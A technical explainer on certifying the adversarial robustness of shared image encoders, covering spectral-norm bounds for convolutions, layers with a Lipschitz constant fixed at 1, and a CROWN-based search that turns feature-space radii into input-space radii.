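A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, its kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. This operation is linear, so it can be written as a matrix. The first layer of the REaaS encoder has only 432 kernel weights, but the matrix that maps a 32 × 32 colour image to the layer's 16 output channels has 16,384 rows and 3,072 columns. Bounding the encoder's Lipschitz constant requires the spectral norm of this matrix.

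Yoshida and Miyato arrange the kernel as a smaller matrix, with one row per output channel and one column per weight feeding into that channel, and run power iteration on it. The matrix's norm measures how far the layer can stretch a single window of the image. But neighbouring windows overlap, so a change to one pixel affects several outputs.

The kernel (1, 1) adds each pixel in a row to its neighbour. Reshaped into a one-row matrix, it has a norm of √2. But on a row of equal pixels, every output is twice the input (if the last pixel's neighbour is taken to be the first), so the norm of the convolution is 2. The kernel (√2, 0) has the same reshaped norm, and the norm of its convolution is also √2.

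For a k × k kernel that moves one pixel at a time, the true norm is between one and k times the reshaped norm. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) describes a convolution as extracting windows and then multiplying them by a matrix. Each pixel enters at most k² windows, so the extraction stretches an image by at most a factor of k, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound holds because an image that is blank outside one window can already be stretched by the reshaped norm.

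The upper limit is attainable. *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (2019) calculates a norm of εck² for a kernel with c input channels, c output channels and all weights equal to ε. The reshaped matrix has a norm of only εck.

In the REaaS encoder, two of the convolutions have 3 × 3 kernels that move one pixel at a time, and two have 4 × 4 kernels that move two pixels at a time, so each pixel falls in at most four of their windows. The possible factors for layers like these are 3, 2, 3 and 2, so reshaped norms could understate the product of the true norms by a factor of up to 36. Penalising the reshaped norm still helps somewhat, because lowering it also lowers an upper bound on the true norm, but it can penalise the wrong layers most heavily.

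Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, showed how to compute the true spectral norm of a convolution quickly. A convolution that wraps around at the image borders scales each wave pattern without changing its frequency, and the Fourier transform of the kernel gives the scaling factors for all frequencies at once. With several channels, each frequency has its own small matrix describing how the channels mix, and the norm of the convolution is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. For n × n images with m channels, the computing time grows as n²m²(m + log n), compared with n⁶m³ for a direct calculation on the large matrix. Doubling the side of the image makes the direct calculation take 64 times as long, but the Fourier calculation only a little over four times as long.

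Real layers usually pad the border with zeros instead of wrapping around. *LEAN* (2020), a method for removing unneeded parts of networks, uses the same Fourier calculation and treats the difference as negligible for large enough images. The last convolution in the REaaS encoder produces maps of only 8 × 8, where the border makes up a much larger share. Running power iteration on the convolution itself avoids the approximation. Each iteration applies the layer, without its bias, to an image-shaped v and then applies the transposed convolution to the result. This works for any padding and step size, without writing out the large matrix.

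The norm also depends on the size of the image. For example, the kernel (1, −1) with wrap-around borders subtracts neighbouring pixels. Its norm is 2 on a row of four pixels, attained by the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), but 1.73 on a row of three, where no alternating pattern fits. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend computing the norms at the image size the encoder will process in use. This is simple in REaaS because the service rescales every picture to 32 × 32.

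### Batch normalisation and shortcuts

Many image encoders contain batch normalisation, which subtracts a channel's mean over the mini-batch, divides by its standard deviation s, and multiplies by a learned factor g. After training, the network uses stored values for the mean and s, so the layer becomes a fixed linear map plus a constant. The map's spectral norm is the largest |g|/s among the channels. Qu and colleagues list batch normalisation among the layers they treat as linear transformations, though the encoder in their experiments has none.

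The penalty would be nearly meaningless without this factor in the product. Suppose a convolution has a norm of 4, and all its output channels have s = 2 and g = 1. The convolution and the normalisation together contribute 4 · 0.5 = 2. If training halves the convolution's weights and bias, its norm falls to 2, but s also falls to 1, so the normalised output does not change. A penalty on the convolution's norm alone would fall by half, but with the factor included, the contribution is still 2 · 1 = 2.

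Norm control can still help when a network uses batch normalisation. Sedghi and colleagues trained a residual network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 and periodically clipped the singular values of its convolutions that exceeded a limit. Test error fell from 6.2% to 5.3%. They conclude that the two methods complement each other, at least for accuracy on unperturbed images.

With residual shortcuts, a block that computes x + φ(x) has a Lipschitz bound of 1 plus the constant of φ. A penalty that follows this bound therefore has to multiply terms of the form 1 + σ_a σ_b, where σ_a and σ_b are the spectral norms of the two weight layers inside φ. The 1 is sometimes needed, as in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, where the identity plus the constant kernel from above has a norm of exactly 1 + εck². Yang and colleagues derive their penalty for a plain chain of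 layers but apply it to ResNet18, whose standard design has both shortcuts and batch normalisation. For that network, the sum of squares is a heuristic that no longer bounds the Lipschitz constant.

### How the penalty can fall without benefit

The batch-normalisation example has a counterpart in MoCo, even when the encoder has no normalisation layers. The following argument is derived from the formulas, not from experiments.

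Qu and colleagues give cosine similarity as an example of the similarity measure in MoCo's loss. Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of two vectors, so (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) have a similarity of 1. If training halves the weights and bias of the encoder's last layer, the feature vectors keep their directions and MoCo's loss stays the same. The norm product halves, which lowers the total objective, but the certified radius does not change, as with any rescaling of the features.

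The halving can go on indefinitely. For any encoder there is another with a lower objective and identical certificates, so the objective has no minimum. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the features, so the loss penalises only collapse in direction. With a plain dot product, shrinking the features would pull all the scores towards zero and raise the loss.

A real training run may not drift far this way, because the product penalty pushes only weakly once the norms are small. The loss also does not depend on the length of the last layer's weights, so its gradient is perpendicular to them and each finite step along it lengthens them slightly. This gradient grows as the weights shrink, so the lengthening may balance the shrinking caused by the penalty. A logarithmic penalty would be more prone to this drift, since its push increases as the norms approach zero.

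Layers outside the penalty can also offset its effect. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes MoCo as comparing projections, the outputs of a small additional network, or head, that follows the encoder. The second version of MoCo uses this head only for pre-training. If the penalty does not cover the head, the encoder's features can shrink while the head's weights grow to compensate, whatever the similarity measure. In supervised pre-training, the output layer's weights can compensate in the same way.

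Yang and colleagues saw such a shift in a toy experiment with four points in the plane and eight hidden units. Their penalty kept the hidden layer's norm down, but the norm of the unpenalised readout grew. Rescaling cannot be the whole explanation, because the distance to the nearest adversarial example found by an attack also increased, and rescaling does not change that distance. Yoshida and Miyato's all-layer penalty also applies to the readout, but in the same experiment it mostly reduced the readout's norm and failed to control the hidden layer's.

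The simplest check is the normalised margin, R_F divided by the norm product, but it requires a downstream classifier. Before a client has trained one, the company can take a fixed set of image pairs and divide the average distance between their feature vectors by the norm product. For example, if the product falls from 12 to 3 during training and the average distance falls from 2 to 0.5, the ratio stays at 0.17 and the penalty has only rescaled the features. If the distance falls only to 1, the ratio doubles.

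The full list of singular values shows where a layer changed. If a layer has singular values 4, 2 and 1, its spectral norm can be halved by changing them to 2, 1 and 0.5, which only rescales the layer, or to 2, 2 and 1, which reduces only the largest stretch. The norm is 2 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Even the second change helps only if the classes don't depend mainly on the direction whose stretch was reduced, so the singular values can supplement the margin but not replace it.

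The company could also remove the incentive to shrink the last layer by penalising the norm product divided by the average distance between the feature vectors of different pictures. Shrinking the layer would then lower both quantities by the same factor and leave the penalty unchanged. Dividing by the average length of the feature vectors would be less safe, because a large bias in the last layer can make every vector longer without moving any two of them apart.

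## Fixing the Lipschitz constant by construction

A company that trains with a spectral-norm penalty learns the encoder's norm product only when training ends, because the penalty competes with the pre-training loss and nothing determines in advance where the two will balance. The company can instead choose a constant first and build every layer so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed it. Designers usually choose 1 for each layer, because a chain of such layers has a constant of at most 1 at any depth. Choosing 1 loses nothing, since clients can undo any overall rescaling of the features. It also simplifies the certificate, because with L = 1, R_F / L is just R_F, so the carmaker can use the radius of its own classifier as the radius for the picture.

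### Between penalty and constraint

Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks in 2017. As Brau and colleagues describe them, they add a term to the loss for each weight matrix W:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F².

Here I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a square matrix, the term is zero exactly when W is orthogonal, so that it preserves the length of every vector and all its singular values are 1. The term pulls every singular value towards 1 from both sides, whereas the spectral-norm penalty only pulls the largest one down, so training cannot keep reducing this term by shrinking the last layer.

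Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on this term alone, with the right step size, is one step of Björck's algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. Each step turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 over four steps. A singular value of 3 would become −9 and then diverge, so one first scales the matrix down to a norm of at most 1.

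During training, however, there is time for only a few such steps between updates, and each update on the main loss pulls the weights away again. The norms end up near 1, but nothing strictly limits them. If ten layers each finished at 1.05, the product of their norms would be 1.63, and the company would have to measure that product after training. A Parseval network has a better-shaped penalty but still no guaranteed Lipschitz constant.

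### Dividing by the norm

Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds the limit into the layer. The training program stores an unconstrained matrix V and estimates its spectral norm σ by power iteration. The layer multiplies its input by V/σ. Gradient descent updates V, and the next step divides by a new estimate of σ.

The earlier matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) has singular values 2.288 and 0.874. Dividing the matrix by 2.288 changes them to 1 and 0.382. But power iteration approaches the norm from below. If it stopped at its first estimate, 2.236, the layer's norm after division would be 1.023. Ten such layers could have a combined Lipschitz constant of 1.26, and a certificate that assumed a constant of 1 would then overstate the radius by 26%.

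Such errors have occurred in practice. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference software for GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for an even larger share of the set.

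Gram iteration avoids the underestimate by approaching the spectral norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and tightens this bound by repeatedly squaring the matrix WᵀW. In the example, the successive upper bounds are 2.449, 2.300 and 2.288. A company could train with power iteration and run Gram iteration once on the finished weights.

Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), by Prach and Lampert, need no estimate. They divide each column of V by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of VᵀV, which guarantees a norm of at most 1. In the example, dividing the columns by √6 and √2 makes the singular values 1 and 0.577.

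Both methods limit the largest singular value and let the others fall below 1. If every layer multiplied a difference between two images by 0.382, that difference would shrink to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size after ten layers. The Lipschitz constant would still be 1, but a classifier that relied on this difference would have almost no margin.

### Orthogonal weights from free parameters

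Orthogonal layers avoid this shrinkage because they preserve every distance. An ordinary gradient descent step would break a weight matrix's orthogonality, so these layers use a parameterization, which computes the orthogonal matrix from an unconstrained trainable matrix θ.

The Cayley map does so in two steps. It first forms A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. It then computes

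Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Transposing I − A gives I + A, and the two matrices commute, so the factors in QᵀQ cancel and leave I. For example, let θ have 0.5 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). This Q is a rotation, so it preserves lengths. Every θ gives an orthogonal Q, so the optimiser can change θ freely. As Luo and colleagues note, the map cannot produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, such as reflections.

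For a convolution, one can apply the map to the small channel-mixing matrix at each frequency of the Fourier transform. The resulting kernel usually covers the whole image, so an ordinary convolution would take too much computation. The layer therefore has to transform its input to the frequency domain and back every time it runs, even after training.

Orthogonal layers also need a suitable activation. ReLU maps (−3, 4) and (−1, 4) to the same vector, (0, 4), so it loses the distance between them, which the weights had preserved. Many of these networks instead use MinMax, which sorts pairs of values. It turns (−3, 4) into (4, −3), which has the same length.

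### Keeping the weights orthogonal while training

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the optimiser so that they stay orthogonal. Let X be the current matrix and G the gradient of the loss. The optimiser computes XᵀG and keeps only its skew-symmetric part, S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2. It then replaces X with X · exp(−ηS), where η is the step size and exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … is the matrix exponential. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new matrix is a product of two orthogonal matrices and is therefore orthogonal too.

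For instance, let X be the 2 × 2 identity, let G have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and let η be 0.1. An ordinary gradient step gives a matrix with singular values about 1.006 and 0.806. In the new update, S has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the step is a rotation by 0.1 radians.

Computing the exponential exactly at every step would be slow, and large networks train with small steps, so Hu and colleagues cut the series off after the second, third or fourth power, depending on the size of the update. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, stopping at the second power stretches vectors by a factor of about 1.0000001, which would compound to about 1% after 100,000 steps. To correct this error, they replace X with the nearest orthogonal matrix, computed by singular value decomposition, at the end of each epoch. The optimiser also averages its recent path every few steps, which makes training more stable.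 Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 falls from 73.2% to 72.3% without the correction and to 72.4% without the averaging. The paper's pseudocode omits the skew-symmetric step, without which the exponential would not be orthogonal, so an implementation should follow the paper's formula.

The methods differ in what they guarantee and in what they cost:

| Method | Guarantee | Extra work in training | Extra work at inference |
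|---|---|---|---|
| Parseval penalty | norms near 1 | a few matrix products per update | none |
| Spectral normalisation | norm of 1, apart from estimation error | power iteration at every update | none, if the divided weights are stored |
| Cayley map, dense layer | orthogonal | a matrix inverse in every pass, and a gradient through it | none, if Q is stored |
| Cayley map, convolution | orthogonal | an inverse for every frequency, plus Fourier transforms | two Fourier transforms per layer |
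| Optimisation in LipNeXt | orthogonal, apart from truncation error | at most five matrix products per update, one decomposition per epoch | none |

Rounding errors affect every row. Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and Brau and colleagues caution that whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

### Why attention has no constant

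None of these methods is enough for a standard transformer. An image transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each as a vector, called a token. Its attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of all tokens, and the weights also depend on the tokens, through their dot products.

The effect appears even with three one-number tokens, 0, a and −a, and all weight matrices equal to 1. The first token has a dot product of 0 with every token, so it gives each an attention weight of one third, and its output is 0. If it moves from 0 to a small number t, its attention weights shift towards a and away from −a, and its output moves by about t · (2a² + 1)/3. The layer therefore multiplies the change by about 1 when a = 1, 67 when a = 10 and 6,667 when a = 100. No single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, even though every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1.

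Pixel values are bounded, so a transformer may still have a finite constant on real pictures, but the known bounds are too large to use. Luo and colleagues list two general bounds for a single attention layer. For a common image transformer with 197 tokens, inputs within a ball of radius 1 and every weight factor equal to 1, the tighter bound is about 54. Multiplying this over twelve layers gives more than 10²⁰. Layer normalisation can increase the bound further because it divides each token by its standard deviation, which can be close to zero.

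Researchers have made attention Lipschitz by replacing its dot product with distances or cosine similarity. With distances, the Lipschitz bound still grows with the number of tokens. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Shifting instead of attending

*LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) and the network of Hu and colleagues both remove attention and instead move information between patches by shifting some of the channels one position to the side. With wrap-around borders, a shift only reorders the values, so it preserves the distance between any two inputs.

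LipShiFT adapts ShiftViT, an earlier transformer design that replaced attention with shifts. Menon and colleagues replace GELU with MinMax, and replace ShiftViT's normalisation with one that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. These changes make the Lipschitz constant finite but do not fix it at 1. The reported constants range from 26.69 on Tiny-ImageNet to 427.2 on CIFAR-10.

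Menon and colleagues also take the questionable step of multiplying the computed Lipschitz constant by 1 − p when they certify, where p is the share of the network's values that dropout randomly sets to zero during training. This enlarges every radius, and they give no proof that it is valid. The dropout layers of PyTorch, the software they use, do nothing at inference. If theirs work the same way, a dropout rate of 0.6 would make every radius 2.5 times too large. The paper reports its highest certified accuracy at that rate and attributes it to this scaling. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 model trained without generated images still classified 65.0% of pictures correctly, above the certified 63.2%. This result is consistent with valid certificates but does not prove that they are valid.

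The following results are for a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. CertViT is a transformer with distance-based attention. CHORD LiResNet is a residual network and the best earlier method that Menon and colleagues list. LipShiFT and CHORD LiResNet both used additional computer-generated images for training on the two CIFAR datasets, but only CHORD LiResNet used them on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
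|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipShiFT | 49 million | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CertViT | 41 million | 75.1% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CHORD LiResNet | 49 million | 87.0% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipShiFT | 49 million | 44.5% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CertViT | 49 million | 46.2% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CHORD LiResNet | 49 million | 62.1% | 50.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipShiFT | 49 million | 36.2% | 28.1% |
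| Tiny-ImageNet | CertViT | 91 million | 36.3% | 2.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | CHORD LiResNet | 49 million | 48.4% | 37.0% |

LipNeXt has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design. Each block adds a learned position signal and multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R. It then shifts a quarter of the channels, with one sixteenth of all channels moving in each of four directions, and multiplies by Rᵀ. Finally, it applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 85.0% with this design, 62.2% without the shifts, and 79.0% when all the channels are shifted.

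The strongest earlier network in most of the comparisons by Hu and colleagues is BRONet (2025), which uses orthogonal convolutions. Without generated images, the results are:

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | at 72/255 | at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
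| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
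| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

At similar size, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher than BRONet's. A large AOL network has a higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 (49.0%), but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. The larger LipNeXt has lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at the two larger radii on CIFAR-10, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt reaches 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certifies 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii, while BRONet reaches 87.2% clean accuracy and certifies 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5%. On CIFAR-100, LipNeXt reaches 63.6% clean accuracy and certifies 55.2%, 39.2% and 28.3%, while BRONet reaches 61.6% and certifies 49.1%, 37.7% and 27.2%.

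For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a small and a large radius:

| Radius | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| 36/255 | BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| 36/255 | LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
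| 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| 1 | LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the small radius, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet that is less than a twentieth of its size but had extra training data. The gain at radius 1 is much larger, though the only earlier network to compare with at that radius is small. LipNeXt's more convincing advantage is its training speed. On eight H100 processors, a billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per epoch, while the much smaller BRONet takes 10.5 because of its Fourier transforms.

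### From classifiers to shared encoders

LipNeXt and LipShiFT are classifiers trained with labels and a loss that widens the gaps between class scores. Neither paper freezes the network and trains new classifiers on its features, as the company's clients would. Hu and colleagues leave training on image-text pairs, the usual way to obtain a general-purpose encoder, to future work. These results therefore do not show how far apart such a network would keep classes it had not trained on.

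A company might prefer to constrain the encoder it already has. If that is a plain ReLU encoder, the company can easily divide each layer's weights by their norm and scale the biases to match, but this only rescales the features, so the certified radius doesn't change.

Replacing each trained matrix with the nearest orthogonal one changes the features. If the old layer multiplied one direction by 0.01 and another by 4, the new layer would scale both equally, so the encoder would need retraining. The Cayley map and LipNeXt's optimiser have the same problem, because they can start from trained weights only if these are already orthogonal. A Parseval penalty can be added during further training, but again without a guaranteed result. CertViT starts from pre-trained transformers and alternates between shrinking the weights and recovering accuracy, but it requires distance-based attention from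 the start, and its certified accuracies are the low ones in the table above.

In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) instead trained a new encoder to imitate an existing one, DreamSim, which joins the features of three image transformers to measure how similar two pictures look. The new encoder is a convolutional network built from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The researchers first trained it to reproduce DreamSim's features on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on NIGHT, a dataset in which people judged which of two pictures, x₀ and x₁, looks more like a reference picture x.

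LipSim scales every feature vector to length 1. This step can enlarge distances between short vectors but not between vectors that are at least 1 long, so the system abstains when a vector is too short. That never happened on NIGHT. If the encoder f finds x₀ more similar to x, the choice has a certified radius of

R = f(x) · (f(x₀) − f(x₁)) / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂.

This is the exact radius of a readout whose weight difference is f(x₀) − f(x₁), with L = 1. If the numerator is 0.1 and the two feature vectors are 0.5 apart, no change to x smaller than 0.2 can reverse the choice.

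Ghazanfari and colleagues also used LipSim for image retrieval, so it comes closer to being a shared encoder than LipNeXt or LipShiFT. But retrieval only compares feature vectors, which is a narrower test than training new classifiers for traffic signs or X-rays. Little published work seems to test a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant as a shared encoder for new classifiers.

Recent research on large pre-trained encoders has mostly left their layers unconstrained. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies three frozen vision-language encoders, including CLIP, by adding noise to 10,000 copies of each image. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) also uses noise to obtain an encoder with a known Lipschitz constant. If all feature vectors have length 1, averaging them over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives a constant of at most √(2/π)/σ,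 or about 1.6 for σ = 0.5. This also works for transformers, but the average can only be estimated by sampling.

Other methods estimate the Lipschitz constant of the existing encoder. The certificate in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) depends on an estimated local constant. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) calls a result fully certified only when the global constant is known exactly, as in a network built to have a constant of 1. With an estimate, the certificate is guaranteed only if the estimate is at least as large as the true local constant.

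## Converting a feature-space radius into an input-space radius

To convert a feature-space radius R_F into an input-space radius, a client needs a bound on how far a change in the input can move the encoder's features. The product of the layers' spectral norms gives one bound for all images, but it is loose, and an estimated local Lipschitz constant may be too small. In the REaaS system of Qu and colleagues, the company that provides the encoder computes a guaranteed bound for each image at the client's request. This works for any encoder that CROWN can handle, whether or not it was trained with a spectral-norm penalty.

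### The two interfaces

Neither the encoder provider nor the client can run CROWN on the full classifier g(f(x)), because the provider has only the weights of f and the client has only those of g. An ordinary encoder service offers only a Feature-API, which takes an image and returns its feature vector. REaaS adds the F2IPerturb-API, which takes an image x and a feature-space radius R_F and returns an input-space radius R.

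To certify a picture of a stop sign, the carmaker first sends it to the Feature-API and receives 256 numbers. It runs g on them and computes R_F on its own machine, either with CROWN or by smoothing g. Then it sends the picture again with R_F, which is the only number the company learns about the classifier, and the company replies with R.

If the carmaker smooths g, it adds the noise to the feature vector it already has, so the noisy copies need no further queries. R then has the same small probability of error as R_F, since the conversion is deterministic.

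### The search for R

The company is looking for the largest r such that every perturbation shorter than r moves the features by less than R_F:

R = max r, subject to ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ < R_F for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < r.

Finding the largest shift exactly is impractical for a deep network. The company therefore computes an upper bound on it, written R′_F, and searches for r by repeated halving:

1. Set ρ_L = 0 and ρ_U = 10.
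2. Let ρ be the midpoint of ρ_L and ρ_U.
3. For each feature i, use CROWN to compute L_i and U_i, a lower and an upper bound on the change in that feature under any perturbation of length up to ρ.
4. Combine them into R′_F = √(max(L₁², U₁²) + … + max(L_d², U_d²)), where d is the number of features.
5. If R′_F < R_F, accept ρ by setting ρ_L = ρ. Otherwise, reject it by setting ρ_U = ρ.
6. Go back to step 2 until ρ_U − ρ_L is at most 0.001, then return ρ_L.

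The interval starts at length 10 and halves each round. After 13 rounds it is still 0.0012 long, and after 14 it is 0.0006, so the search takes 14 rounds. Qu and colleagues found that finer precision would change the average certified radius by less than 0.001.

The client's pictures can differ in size from the encoder's input. Bilinear interpolation, the usual way to rescale a picture, is a linear map, so the company can treat it as an extra first layer and run the same search. R then applies to the client's original picture. Qu and colleagues also adapted the search to text, where R is the number of words an attacker may replace with synonyms.

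### How CROWN bounds a feature

CROWN encloses each activation function between two straight lines and picks one according to the sign of the weight that follows. Suppose a feature equals 2 · ReLU(y₁) − 3 · ReLU(y₂). For an upper bound, CROWN replaces ReLU(y₁) with its upper line and ReLU(y₂) with its lower line, because a larger ReLU(y₂) makes the feature smaller. For a lower bound, it swaps the lines.

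Both bounds are now linear in y₁ and y₂, which are linear in the outputs of the layer below. Substituting for y₁ and y₂ gives new weights on those outputs, and CROWN applies the same sign rule to them. It repeats this down to the pixels, where the upper bound has the form a · x + c. A perturbation of length up to ρ can raise this by at most ρ‖a‖₂, so the feature never exceeds a · x + c + ρ‖a‖₂. The lower bound works the same way with a minus sign.

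To draw the lines, CROWN needs the range of each ReLU's input. In the first layer, the inputs are linear in the pixels, so their ranges follow directly. For every later layer, CROWN runs the whole back-substitution from that layer down to the pixels.

If a ReLU's input ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1; slope 1 leaves less slack if the range is −1 to 3, and slope 0 leaves less if it is −3 to 1. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, required the upper and lower lines to be parallel. Zhang and colleagues report that choosing the slopes separately improved the certified bounds by up to 26%. If the range does not include zero, there is no slack because the ReLU is linear over that range.

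### One round by hand

Take an invented encoder with two inputs and two features:

f₁ = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂),

f₂ = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂).

At x = (1, 0.2), the features are 1.2 and 0.8. Let R_F be 0.6. The first four midpoints (5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625) fail the test, so the fifth is ρ = 0.3125.

Within that distance x₁ stays positive, so its ReLU leaves it unchanged. But x₂ can range from −0.1125 to 0.5125, so ReLU(x₂) lies between x₂ and 0.82(x₂ + 0.1125). The upper bound on f₁ is therefore x₁ + 0.82x₂ + 0.092. It equals 1.256 at x and can rise by at most 0.3125 · √(1 + 0.82²) = 0.404, to 1.660. Since f₁(x) is 1.2, U₁ is 0.460. The lower bound on f₁ is x₁ + x₂, which can fall by at most 0.3125 · √2, so L₁ is −0.442. The minus sign in f₂ swaps the roles of the two bounds on ReLU(x₂), so L₂ is −0.460 and U₂ is 0.442.

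The combined bound is R′_F = √(0.460² + 0.460²) = 0.651. This is more than 0.6, so the company rejects R = 0.3125. The next midpoint, R = 0.156, gives a bound of 0.3125 and passes. R = 0.234 gives 0.476 and also passes. After 14 rounds, the company returns R = 0.289.

### Sound but conservative

The search always returns a safe radius R. It accepts only radii that pass a test based on an upper bound, so a perturbation shorter than R moves the features by less than R_F, and g keeps its label within that distance. If no midpoint passes, the search returns 0, which is also safe.

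But the search can reject a safe radius, as it did with 0.3125 in the example. No perturbation of that length moves the two features by more than 0.442, and the largest safe radius is 0.424. The straight lines cause only a little of the difference, since R′_F would still have been 0.625 with exact bounds on each feature. Most of it comes from step 4, where the formula assumes that the largest changes in f₁ and f₂ happen at once, although different perturbations cause them.

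The loss in radius can grow with the number of features. For an encoder that is a single linear layer with matrix W, Qu and colleagues prove that the bounds on each feature are exact. Combining them gives R′_F = ρ · ‖W‖_F, where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm, but the true largest shift is ρ times the spectral norm. With 256 features, the Frobenius norm can be up to 16 times the spectral norm, which happens when all the singular values are equal. The search would then return only a sixteenth of the radius that R_F / L certifies.

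For other encoders, the search certifies a larger radius than the norm product does. The earlier pair of layers, diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2), has a norm product of 4, which turns an R_F of 0.6 into a radius of 0.15. CROWN multiplies the two matrices together, and their product is the identity, so the search certifies about 0.42. Both radii are valid, so the company could compute both and return the larger.

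Separating the encoder from the classifier also reduces the certified radius, because the company has to guard against feature shifts that would not affect g's output. When Qu and colleagues instead ran CROWN on the encoder and classifier together, as a client with the encoder's weights could, the average certified radius was 11 to 14% larger.

### Why the spectral norms still matter

The search never uses the norm product, but smaller spectral norms can still help it. No row of a weight matrix is longer than the matrix's spectral norm, so smaller norms limit the ranges of the ReLU inputs. Fewer of these ranges then include zero, and the lines fit the ReLUs more closely. The norm product also bounds ‖a‖₂, the length of the vector of pixel weights that CROWN computes, because back-substitution multiplies the layers' weight matrices together with line slopes between 0 and 1.

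A smaller spectral norm doesn't guarantee a larger radius, though. A linear encoder with 256 singular values of 1 has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 16. Another with one singular value of 4 and 255 of 0.1 has a spectral norm of 4 and a Frobenius norm of 4.3. For the same R_F, the search would give the second encoder almost four times the radius of the first, because the combined bound for a linear encoder depends on all the singular values and not just the largest, which is the one a spectral-norm penalty targets.

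### Queries and server time

The alternative for a client without the encoder's weights is to smooth the whole chain. In training, such a client adds fresh noise to every picture in each epoch and has to request new features each time. With REaaS, it requests the features once and adds any noise to them locally. Qu and colleagues trained their downstream classifiers for 25 epochs and smoothed with 100,000 noisy copies, which leads to the following costs:

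| Cost | Smoothing the whole chain | REaaS |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per training input | 25 | 1 |
| Queries per test input | 100,000 | 2 |
| Server time per test input | about 73 seconds | about 1.05 seconds |

For 10,000 test pictures, the server time comes to more than eight days with smoothing and about three hours with REaaS.

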